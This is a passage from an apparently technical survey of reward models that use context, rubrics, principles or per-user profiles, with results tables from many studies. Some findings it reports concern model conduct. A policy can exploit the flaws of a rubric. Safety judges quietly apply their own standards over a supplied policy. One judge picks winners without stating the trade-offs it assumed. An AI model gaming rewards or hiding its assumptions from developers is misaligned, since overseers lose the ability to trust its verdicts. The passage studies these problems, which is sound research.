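| | No context | Criterion | Scenario | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
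| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Human check | – | 97.0 | 95.0 | – |

Even without specific training, reward models made good use of a plainly stated criterion. They did worse with scenarios, from which they had to infer the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 74.8% seems low given that it wrote the scenarios, but this is partly because it rated each answer separately out of 10 and the researchers broke ties at random.

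Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral model on about 34,000 comparisons, roughly 20,000 of them from their own dataset. Its accuracy rose by 21 points with scenarios and by 11 points on the system prompts, which it had not trained on. The same training raised the scenario accuracy of a much smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 90.9%.

The test closest to ordinary use had 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Nobody had recorded the voters' reasons, so GPT-4 guessed a likely criterion from the prompt and the two answers. Adding this guess raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the voter had chosen, the criterion it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. In terms of the bound, the model could judge within a context, but GPT-4 couldn't tell from the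 prompt and answers which context applied. The 90.9% is probably too high, though, because a criterion written with knowledge of the vote can reveal the vote.

### Instructions that models ignored

The same study gave models two instructions that conflict with ordinary judgement. One was to treat the conversation as a game of nonsense and rate responses at random, which should have lowered agreement with the recorded preferences to about 50%. The other was to help collect bad examples by rating poor responses higher, which should have reversed most verdicts.

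UltraRM normally agreed with 77.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and it still agreed with 71.9% when told to reward bad answers. With the same instruction, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct barely changed on Preference Bench, going from 88.3% agreement to 86.5%. GPT-4 Turbo did better, with agreement falling to 39.3% on the Chatbot Arena votes and 30.9% on Preference Bench. The fine-tuned Mistral model's agreement fell to 51.8% on the votes and 29.3% on Preference Bench.

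No developer wants a reward model that favours nonsense, but the results with these strange instructions show that a model can be highly accurate with a sensible context partly because the context happens to match its existing biases.

### Profiles from a handful of choices

A description of a user could serve as context for all of that user's prompts, whereas a criterion applies to only one. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five user profiles and choose between the answers in the test set as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo only a small sample of each user's choices and asked it to infer a profile from them. The fine-tuned Mistral model used the inferred profile to predict the user's remaining choices.

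| Accuracy (%) | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | Original profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five users | 52.8 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |
| User 3 | 31.3 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| User 5 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 |

User 3's tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, so without a profile the model did much worse than guessing. Two choices were enough to raise its accuracy above 50%. Accuracy improved much less for User 5, even with the original profile.

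Thirty-two comparisons is a small number to ask of someone, so this is an encouraging result, but the simulated users were unusually convenient. The researchers dropped profiles whose choices changed too often when the answers swapped places, and they kept five that differed clearly from one another. Real people are less consistent and may differ in ways that a paragraph doesn't capture. (A false profile would steer the scores just as well as a true one.)

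The preference-reversal dataset is mostly in English and limited to single exchanges, and its preferences are synthetic, so they may not match those of real users. Later work tried to use more human data and a wider range of instructions.

### Criteria drawn from real votes

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) began with 10,794 votes from the same website on creative and everyday requests. In a sample of 50, two annotators found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time, which suggests that many of the votes reflected taste. Seven ordinary reward models predicted the votes with average accuracies of only 60% to 69%.

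GPT-4o read each prompt with its two answers and wrote why someone might prefer either one. Each vote thus yielded two test items, one with a criterion supporting the voter's choice and one with a criterion supporting the other answer.

| Accuracy (%) on new topics | Criterion supports the vote | Criterion opposes the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
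| Trained 4B model | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Same model, trained to score answers separately | 78.4 | 76.0 |

The large general models were less accurate when the criterion conflicted with popular preference, so popular taste still influenced their verdicts. Training a small model on criteria removed this gap. Training the same model on the votes without criteria helped very little. Its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on one test set and fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on the other.

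The last row of the table matters for training a policy. The best model reads both answers together and picks one, without scoring each one. When Jia and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry formula to score answers one at a time, it lost about 20 points. They point out that a criterion such as "detailed" is relative, so it is hard to judge an answer on it without another for comparison. The fine-tuned model of Pitis and colleagues also scored answers separately and did very well, but on answers written to fit their criteria.

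Changing the criterion can greatly change how models rank. Jia and colleagues ranked 12 language models by how often each beat a common baseline. When the criterion changed from detailed analysis to concise answers, DeepSeek-R1 fell from first to last and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from last to first.

### Reading a written principle

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model to follow general principles, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. The model reads the principle, the prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, and then scores each answer. They trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others.

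The trained model picked the better answer in 81.9% of pairs, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because the correct answers were those that it and three other models agreed on, which human annotators then checked. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's accuracy fell to 73.9%.

A version trained and tested without principles still scored 67.4%. The test doesn't consist of reversals, so a generally good answer is often good by the stated principle too. The principles therefore contribute closer to 14 points than the 32 points between chance and 81.9%.

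A principle can also correct reward models' tendency to favour long, well-formatted answers even when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues gave their reward model a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of presentation, and the model scored 86.4% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests for this bias, against 75.0% for Qwen3-8B. They also used the reward model to train a policy to refuse gently and offer alternatives, with a single written principle, 2,000 prompts and no new human comparisons. The trained policy gave more refusals of this kind.

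### Rubrics written for each prompt

A principle usually covers many prompts. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one prompt, and a judge model checks an answer against it. (A judge model is a language model that someone has asked to grade answers.) Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the checks into a reward by adding up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets:

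$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

In a rubric for the headache question, listing the warning signs might be essential, saying when to see a doctor important, and brevity optional, with unsafe advice on doses as the pitfall. The careful answer meets every criterion except brevity and scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. The breezy answer is short and contains no unsafe advice, so it scores 1.2/2.9, or 0.41. A rubric for a chat between friends could score the breezy answer higher.

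Dividing by the total weight puts every score between 0 and 1. This gives different prompts a common scale, which comparisons alone can't do, but the scale is only a convention. An answer that scores 0.9 on one rubric may not serve its reader as well as an answer that scores 0.9 on another.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy whose judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was 7%. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which is some evidence that the specific context matters and not just the checklist format.

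A separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts helps to explain the gain.

| How the judge graded answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric and a good reference answer each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which probably favours policies trained with rubrics.

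Later refinements have brought smaller gains. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the fixed weights with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. This added 1.7 points on average across four sets of tasks.

### A rubric can't supply facts that the prompt omits

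A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone is doing step one of the two-step method, so it can still guess the wrong context. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives typical instructions, which tell a model to break the user's prompt into criteria that a judge can mark "yes", "part" or "no". If the prompt doesn't reveal whether a clinician is asking, the model has to assume something when it writes the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a rubric as one draw from a range of plausible rubrics, and warns that a policy can learn to exploit the flaws of a single rubric.

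Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much the guess matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, and human annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. The same judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with the annotators' rubric.

| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
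| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, so most of the error came from choosing the wrong criteria. About 15 points of error remained when the criteria were right. For example, one user asked only what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric required a request for the missing interest rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so rewarded an answer based on an invented rate of 3%.

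Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) had found a similar pattern with principles. Principles that models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgements. Keeping only those that had led to correct verdicts raised accuracy by another 1.5 to 4 points, but this filter only works if the correct verdicts are already known.

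One way to tie a rubric more closely to the facts in a prompt is to change a fact and see which requirements change with it. *MetaRubric* (2026) trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail, such as whether a patient is 40 or 60. An answer gets credit for a criterion only if it covers the point and supports it with evidence. This makes better use of the prompt's context but does not supply facts the prompt leaves out.

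### Whether current judges still ignore stated context

Recent results depend a good deal on what the context requires. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a written policy for deciding whether a user's request was safe. They then changed the policy so that one new version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe, while another counted even neutral questions on sensitive subjects as unsafe.

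On the multilingual test set, the policy changes should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. The judges were also about as accurate without a policy as with the original one, so their agreement with human labels was not evidence that they used the policy.

The judges could interpret the new policies. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most also followed an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Definitions of unfamiliar slang improved their accuracy too. Judges seem to accept new facts readily but resist new standards that conflict with their safety training. Some of that resistance may be desirable, since a judge that accepts any policy will also accept a bad one. But when a company or country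 supplies a legitimate policy of its own, the judge may apply someone else's without any indication.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that merely rephrasing the rubric can change safety judges' verdicts. *RubricEval* (2026) finds that in hard cases, even a single criterion is difficult for judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 to apply, though explicit reasoning improves accuracy.

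The newest judges follow explicit rules very well when the rules don't conflict with their training. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested cases where one answer was better on some criteria and worse on others, for example more complete but less concise. The rule was to name a winner only if an answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did not break it in any of 400 judgements. Six smaller models, run without explicit reasoning, broke a similar rule in 9% to 81% of conflicts.

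When the rubric listed the criteria but didn't specify how to trade them off, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of the 400 judgements. In 119 of those, it didn't state the trade-off it had assumed, so a developer reading those verdicts would have no sign that the rubric had left the trade-off open. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the instructions may not account for all of the difference between conditions.

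A complete rule still leaves the criteria open to interpretation. Pan and colleagues took human data in which each rater had judged pairs of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had also chosen an overall winner. They applied the same rule to 2,707 comparisons in which it produced a winner. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own judgements on the three criteria, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average judgements of the other three raters. Substituting a single other rater's judgements gave a similar increase. The raters used the same named criteria but often disagreed about which answer better met them. An instruction to favour helpful answers would therefore also need to specify whose idea of helpfulness the reward model should use.

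## Learning groups and individual users from comparisons

Most preference datasets don't describe the context, but people's choices carry some information about it. Someone who picks the technical answer to one medical question is more likely to be a clinician, and will probably want a technical answer to the next question too. Some methods use such patterns to sort people into groups and give each group its own reward function, and others use them to learn something about each person.

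Nearly all of these methods need a record of which choices came from the same person. With one, a few choices can be enough to infer that person's group. Suppose that 30% of askers are clinicians and that the reward functions of clinicians and laypeople are already known. By Bayes' rule, one choice of the technical answer raises the probability that the asker is a clinician to 61%. A second such choice, on a similar question, raises it to 85%, and a third to 95%.

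But clinicians and laypeople disagree sharply in this example. Suppose instead that one group picks a certain kind of answer 55% of the time and the other picks it 45% of the time. Starting from even odds, we would need to see someone pick one kind of answer 15 more times than the other to be 95% sure of their group, and that takes about 150 comparisons.

### Sorting people into groups

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF to address the gaps that a single reward leaves. The designer picks the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with one reward function for each. It assigns each person to the reward function that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together, then refits each reward function to the choices of the people assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

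Suppose someone chose the technical answer twice and the plain answer once. The clinicians' reward function gives those three choices a probability of 0.982² × 0.018, or 0.017. The laypeople's function gives them 0.269² × 0.731, or 0.053. The algorithm assigns this person to the laypeople, because a clinician would almost never pick the plain answer. It then treats the assignment as certain, although the choices are only about three times as likely under the laypeople's function.

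In the main test, GPT-4 simulated 60 users, half with one taste and half with the opposite. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every user in the right group. However, it was given the number of groups, which nobody would know for real users. The algorithm can also get stuck, because if one reward function starts out worse than the other for every user, no users are assigned to it and it gets no training data.

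### Training for the worst-off group

The second half of MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy for everyone. At each step, it computes each group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. The usual drift penalty still applies.

As in the earlier example of the clinic and the friends, the result depends on each group's zero point, which comparisons don't determine. In the medical example, a plain answer is worth 1 to laypeople and 0 to clinicians, and a technical answer is worth 0 to laypeople and 4 to clinicians. If we ignore the drift penalty, the rule produces the following policies.

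| Rewards | How often the policy gives the plain answer |
|---|---|
| As above | 80% |
| 5 added to both clinician rewards | 100% |
| 5 added to both layperson rewards | 0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the full MaxMin-RLHF method on three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each trained policy beat the starting model by each group's standard. For the first pair, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward won 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one. Across all three pairs, MaxMin-RLHF beat the single reward with equal groups by 1 to 8 points. The test had only 50 instructions, so one answer could change a win rate by about 2 points. MaxMin-RLHF does seem to protect a small minority,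 but its advantage over a single reward trained on equal groups is mostly too small to be sure of.

### Placing each user between prototypes

Some people fall between groups. A nurse, for example, might want something between the layperson's answer and the doctor's. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) allows for this with the ideal point model, an old idea from psychology. Each user has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and tends to prefer whichever answer is closer to it. PAL learns a small number of prototype points and represents each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them.

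For example, suppose the plain answer is at 0 on a line, the technical answer at 1, and a mixed answer at 0.5. If the layperson prototype is at 0 and the clinician prototype at 1, a nurse with half the weight on each has an ideal point of 0.5 and prefers the mixed answer. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and the space fixed and fits only the weights, which takes a few comparisons.

In a second version of PAL, the prototypes change with the prompt, and an answer's score is essentially a weighted sum of shared reward functions. Adding rewards is different from averaging two groups' choices. If laypeople have a weight of 70% and clinicians 30%, averaging their choices gives the plain answer 51.7% of the votes. Adding their rewards with the same weights gives a difference of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, so the plain answer wins only 38% of the time. Averaging choices describes a crowd,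 or a person whose group we don't know, while adding rewards describes one person whose own taste is a blend.

In one test of PAL, the researchers created the disagreement themselves by adding colour filters to pairs of images so that two groups of users would prefer different colours. PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward. On real judgements of Reddit summaries, extra prototypes made almost no difference, with accuracy at 59.3% for one prototype, 59.7% for five and 59.5% for ten.

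Chen and colleagues blame the summary project's data collection, which gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. This removed much of the disagreement that PAL is supposed to find. That explanation is plausible, but we would also expect this result if the remaining disagreement were mostly noise. In simulations, using several prototypes could reduce accuracy when each user supplied too few comparisons. Each extra prototype also adds a weight to estimate for every new user.

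### Several reward functions and a router

Shen and colleagues designed MiCRo for datasets that don't record who made each choice. It trains several reward functions at once, along with a router that reads the prompt and sets their weights. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_k f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big) \;+\; 0.5 \sum_k f_k(x) \log f_k(x)$$

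Here $r_k$ is the $k$-th reward function, $f_k(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term is the usual penalty, applied to the weighted average of the predicted probabilities. The second term is lowest when all the weights are equal, so it discourages the router from relying on one function.

Suppose two reward functions, one matching laypeople and the other clinicians, have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and someone chose the technical answer. The functions gave that choice probabilities of 0.269 and 0.982, so the weighted average is 0.483 and the first term of the loss is 0.728. The second term is −0.305, so the total loss is 0.423. The clinicians' function contributed 0.295 of the 0.483, or 61%, and the laypeople's function contributed the other 39%. Training adjusts each function as if it were the only one, but scales the adjustment by its share.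 The laypeople's function still changes more on this example because it predicted the choice badly, but it changes only 39% as much as it would have alone. Over many comparisons, the functions can specialise because each is adjusted less on choices that another function predicts better.

The loss favours specialised reward functions only if the same features, such as length or technical vocabulary, explain disagreements across many prompts. Without such a pattern, the functions can all end up much the same. For the medical question alone, a single reward that gives the plain answer a 51.7% chance of being chosen fits the anonymous choices exactly as well as the two-function mixture.

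### Adjusting the router with labelled examples

The first stage produces reward functions with no labels, and a router that has seen only prompts. In the second stage, Shen and colleagues added a description of the context to the router's input. They used about 50 labelled comparisons for each attribute, such as clarity or humour. The reward functions stay fixed. For each example, the algorithm works out better weights and trains the router towards them:

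$$\text{new weight}_k = \frac{f_k\, e^{-L_k/\tau}}{\sum_j f_j\, e^{-L_j/\tau}}$$

$L_k$ is the penalty for function $k$ on that example, and $\tau$ controls how far the weights move.

Suppose the context is "the reader is a clinician" and the preferred answer is the technical one. The penalties are 1.313 for the laypeople's function and 0.018 for the clinicians'. With $\tau = 1$, the update is Bayes' rule, and the weight on the laypeople's function falls from 0.7 to 0.39 while the weight on the clinicians' rises from 0.3 to 0.61.

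Shen and colleagues used much smaller values, 0.001 or 0.0001. At 0.001 the clinicians' function gets practically all the weight. So would a function that gave the preferred answer a 51% chance when another function gave it 50%, because the exponential turns that small difference into odds of about 400 million to one. Each example therefore counts almost entirely toward one function. The router smooths this out by learning from many examples, but 50 is not many if some of the labels are wrong.

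### How much of MiCRo's gain comes from the mixture

Shen and colleagues tested three versions of MiCRo, each trained on different data, on 699 pairs from the preference-reversal dataset of Pitis and colleagues. HelpSteer2 is a public dataset in which people rated answers on five qualities, and preference-700K combines many general datasets.

| Training data for the reward functions | Single reward | MiCRo |
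|---|---|---|
| Preference-reversal data (about 5,800 pairs) | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 (about 23,500 pairs) | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | 80.0% | 81.1% |

The gain of 16 points in the first row is largely due to a weak baseline. The single reward trained on the small dataset strongly favoured lively answers. It was right on 88% of the humour pairs but only 33% of the scientific rigour pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A single reward trained on the large general dataset was right on 93% of the rigour pairs and 94% of the humour pairs. MiCRo's lead over that model was about 1 point, or roughly seven pairs out of 699.

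The single reward's score of 80% on this test is also odd, because Pitis and colleagues built the full dataset so that a model that ignores the context scores 50%. Either the single reward's prompt included the criterion, in which case the mixture added little to a model that already had the context, or the 699 pairs are not balanced in the same way. If the pairs are unbalanced, a model can score well by predicting which responses people generally prefer, and the test measures the use of context less than its name suggests.

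On HelpSteer2's own test pairs, the gain was 2 points, from 76.3% to 78.3%. The more useful finding may be that the second stage needs only 450 labels in total for the preference-reversal test. But MiCRo did worse than the weak single reward on creativity and storytelling, even with 150 examples per attribute.

### Ten reward functions with about three tastes

MiCRo learned ten reward functions for the preference-reversal test. The accuracy of five of them on four of the nine attributes shows what those five had learned.

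| Accuracy (%) | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Creativity | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 4 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| Function 10 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| Function 7 | 37.7 | 22.6 | 86.1 | 96.4 |
| Function 8 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 90.3 | 95.2 |
| Function 9 | 92.5 | 89.3 | 45.8 | 94.1 |

Functions 4 and 10 both score sober answers highly, while 7 and 8 both score lively ones highly. Five of the others mostly resemble one of these pairs. Function 9 is a compromise that does well on everything here except creativity. The ten functions therefore represent roughly three distinct preferences, none of which corresponds to one named attribute or to an identifiable group of people. Shen and colleagues suggest merging functions whose predictions are highly correlated. They found that too many functions do little harm in the first stage but make the router harder to train in the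 second, while too few lower accuracy.

Function 9, the best of the ten functions, averages 77% over the nine attributes, and the router improves on it by about 5 points. Picking the best function for each attribute with hindsight would give 92%. The functions therefore contain most of the information needed, but the router loses about 10 points by weighting them badly. This resembles the result with written criteria, where models judged well within a context but were poor at working out which context applied.

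An alternative is to set the weights from a user's own choices. HyRe, a method from 2024, trains an ensemble of reward functions and then reweights them using a few labelled examples from the target user. Shen and colleagues gave it 16 labelled test examples per attribute. HyRe scored 68.2% with its own ensemble and 89.7% with MiCRo's reward functions. MiCRo's router, which worked from descriptions, scored 82.2%. A few labelled choices were apparently more informative than a sentence about what the user wanted. But HyRe needs labels for every new user, whereas the router can apply what it has learned to any new description.

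### An embedding for each user

Other methods represent each user individually instead of using groups. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces P-RLHF, which learns an embedding, or list of numbers, for each user. The embedding goes in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. In the basic version, it is the sum of a shared part and an individual offset. In another version, it is a weighted combination of a few shared vectors, so one user's data can improve the embeddings of similar users. P-RLHF trains a policy directly, as direct preference optimization does, without a separate reward model.

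P-RLHF has no learned offset for a new user. Unless the user supplies some text about themselves, it uses the shared embedding, which gives roughly the same result as ordinary training. Learning from the new user's choices requires further training.

The first test used ten real annotators of Reddit summaries but simulated their preferences. Seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter one. The policy learned to write long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives someone who always picks the shorter answer an unlimited reward for brevity. But nobody wants an empty summary. Preferring the shorter of the answers they saw is weak evidence of what people want far outside that range, and when a reward is fitted to one user, no other users' choices can correct the mistake.

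In a second test, GPT-4 simulated six users with different tastes. P-RLHF beat ordinary preference training in 91% of comparisons. It also won 70% of comparisons with the starting model when that model was given a written description of each user's taste, though GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the comparisons.

The third test used data from real people, and GPT-4o played the role of those people to judge the responses. P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of comparisons against ordinary training, but on a sample of only 76. Ties counted as wins for both sides. A version without text about the users won 51% on the same sample and 65% on a larger sample of 256. The larger test is better evidence that the embeddings had learned something from users' choices alone.

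### Inferring a user's reward from a few choices

Variational preference learning can handle a new user without retraining. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads several comparisons from one person and produces a probability distribution over a hidden variable $z$. The reward model then takes $z$ as an input. Training maximises

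$$\text{average of } \log P(\text{choice} \mid z) \;-\; \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{the person's choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a fixed starting distribution, the same for everyone. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the person's choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the starting distribution, so that it doesn't read too much into a few choices.

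The second term can also cause the method to collapse into a single reward. This term is zero when the encoder produces the same distribution for every user, so if personal information improves the predictions only slightly, ignoring it can give the best total.

Because $q$ is a distribution, the system can measure its uncertainty about a user and choose questions that would reduce it. For example, a robot putting away dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen could ask about the item that would best distinguish between the likely arrangements.

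Poddar and colleagues also found that comparisons didn't determine the scale of each user's rewards, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. They used a pairwise classification method to keep the rewards within bounds. In three simulated robot environments and two language tasks with conflicting preferences, the method improved on earlier approaches, by 10% to 25% in the language tasks.

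A simpler approach is to learn a few base reward functions and give each user a set of weights:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x, y)$$

Once the base functions are fixed, only a new user's weights are unknown, and ordinary logistic regression on the differences in base scores can fit them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, infer the weights from ten responses by the user. They tested the method on synthetic and real users, and human evaluators preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. The weakness is that the base functions have to cover the user's taste. If none of them measures dry humour, for example, no number of responses from someone who loves it will produce the right weights.

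### Learning from how long people take

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can also predict a user's next choice from past choices included as examples in its input, with no new training. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that for a very simple transformer, with one layer and linear attention, predictions for some users unlike those in its training data stay wrong even with unlimited examples.

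Either-or choices compress the strength of a preference. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, a reward difference of 1 gives an average choice of 0.46, and a difference of 4 gives 0.96. The preference is four times as strong, but the average only about doubles. The simple transformer multiplies such averages by fixed numbers, so a multiplier that correctly recovers the difference of 1 turns the difference of 4 into about 2.1. When several features matter at once, errors like this can reverse a prediction. A deeper network could learn to undo the compression, so the theorem doesn't rule out the approach in general.

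Sun and colleagues add response times, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to the difference in reward. In the example, the average times are 0.23 and 0.12 units, and the ratios are 2 and 8.

On synthetic data, a small GPT-2 model without response times was right 92.5% of the time for familiar kinds of user and 69.4% of the time for unfamiliar ones. With response times, it scored 90.5% and 87.5%. On data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 example choices. With four examples, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

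The food experiment was easier than judging chatbot answers in one respect because the model also received each participant's own ratings of the foods. Someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, so response time would be a much noisier sign of how strongly they prefer one. People also differ in how cautious they are. The decision model absorbs that difference into the scale of each person's rewards, so response times still don't show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's.

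### Writing a persona and a rubric

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer a user's preferences from three of their past choices and the new prompt. The model writes a short persona and a weighted rubric for that situation, then scores each answer. The same user can get different rubrics for different prompts. In one example, the rubric for a music request gave weight to creativity and variety, while the one for a question about moral responsibility gave weight to philosophical engagement.

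The system was first trained on sample evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and good coverage of the user's stated preferences. When scoring, it can write several rubrics and average the results. It can also find similar users and include scores based on their preferences in the average.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on real people's choices from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a large international dataset. The benchmark included only users whose choices looked especially suited to personalisation. All the models in the table were built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

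| Accuracy (%) | Chatbot Arena (131 users) | PRISM (720 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward on pooled choices | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

Variational preference learning and PAL both scored 5 to 10 points lower than a single reward that ignored who was choosing. These results come from a rival team's versions of the methods, and the single reward had trained on the benchmark's unfiltered data, which may have helped it. Still, gaps this large suggest that the earlier successes depended on simulated users who disagreed more sharply and consistently than real people do. A method that splits its data between users learns less from what they have in common, and it has to learn enough about each person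 to make up for that.

P-GenRM beat the single reward by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 points on PRISM, before any averaging over rubrics. Users who made similar choices in the past share some preferences, but their choices alone were a poor substitute for a user's own. Adding eight similar users to 16 rubrics improved accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but adding 16 similar users made accuracy worse than using no extra scores.

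The reward model was also useful for training. Three language models scored an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it at about 3.3 out of 5 for personalised quality, compared with 2.95 for the same model without this training and 3.16 for a 70-billion-parameter version.

### How many choices a new user must supply

On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy depended heavily on the number of past choices per user.

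| Past choices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 59.8 | 64.6 | 72.7 | 72.5 |

With one or two choices, it did worse than the pooled single reward, which scored 67.2%. It therefore makes sense to start new users on the single reward and personalise later. The sudden jump at three choices is a little surprising, and the standard errors are about 2 points, so three is probably not a natural threshold. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that three choices are the fewest that can show whether a preference is consistent.

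Three choices are far fewer than the 150 in the earlier calculation, but that calculation used only the slight difference between two groups' habits. P-GenRM starts with what a language model has learned about people in general. It can use the content of a choice to predict, for instance, that someone who rejected a dogmatic answer about free will would also dislike one about politics. Such predictions can be useful, but they can also be stereotypes, and three choices are too few to correct many of them.

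### When a reward function captures a harmful preference

Pooling comparisons lets the majority outvote a few annotators who like cruel or dangerous answers. All these methods weaken that protection. A mixture can give those annotators their own reward function, and a personal reward model can learn their preferences directly.

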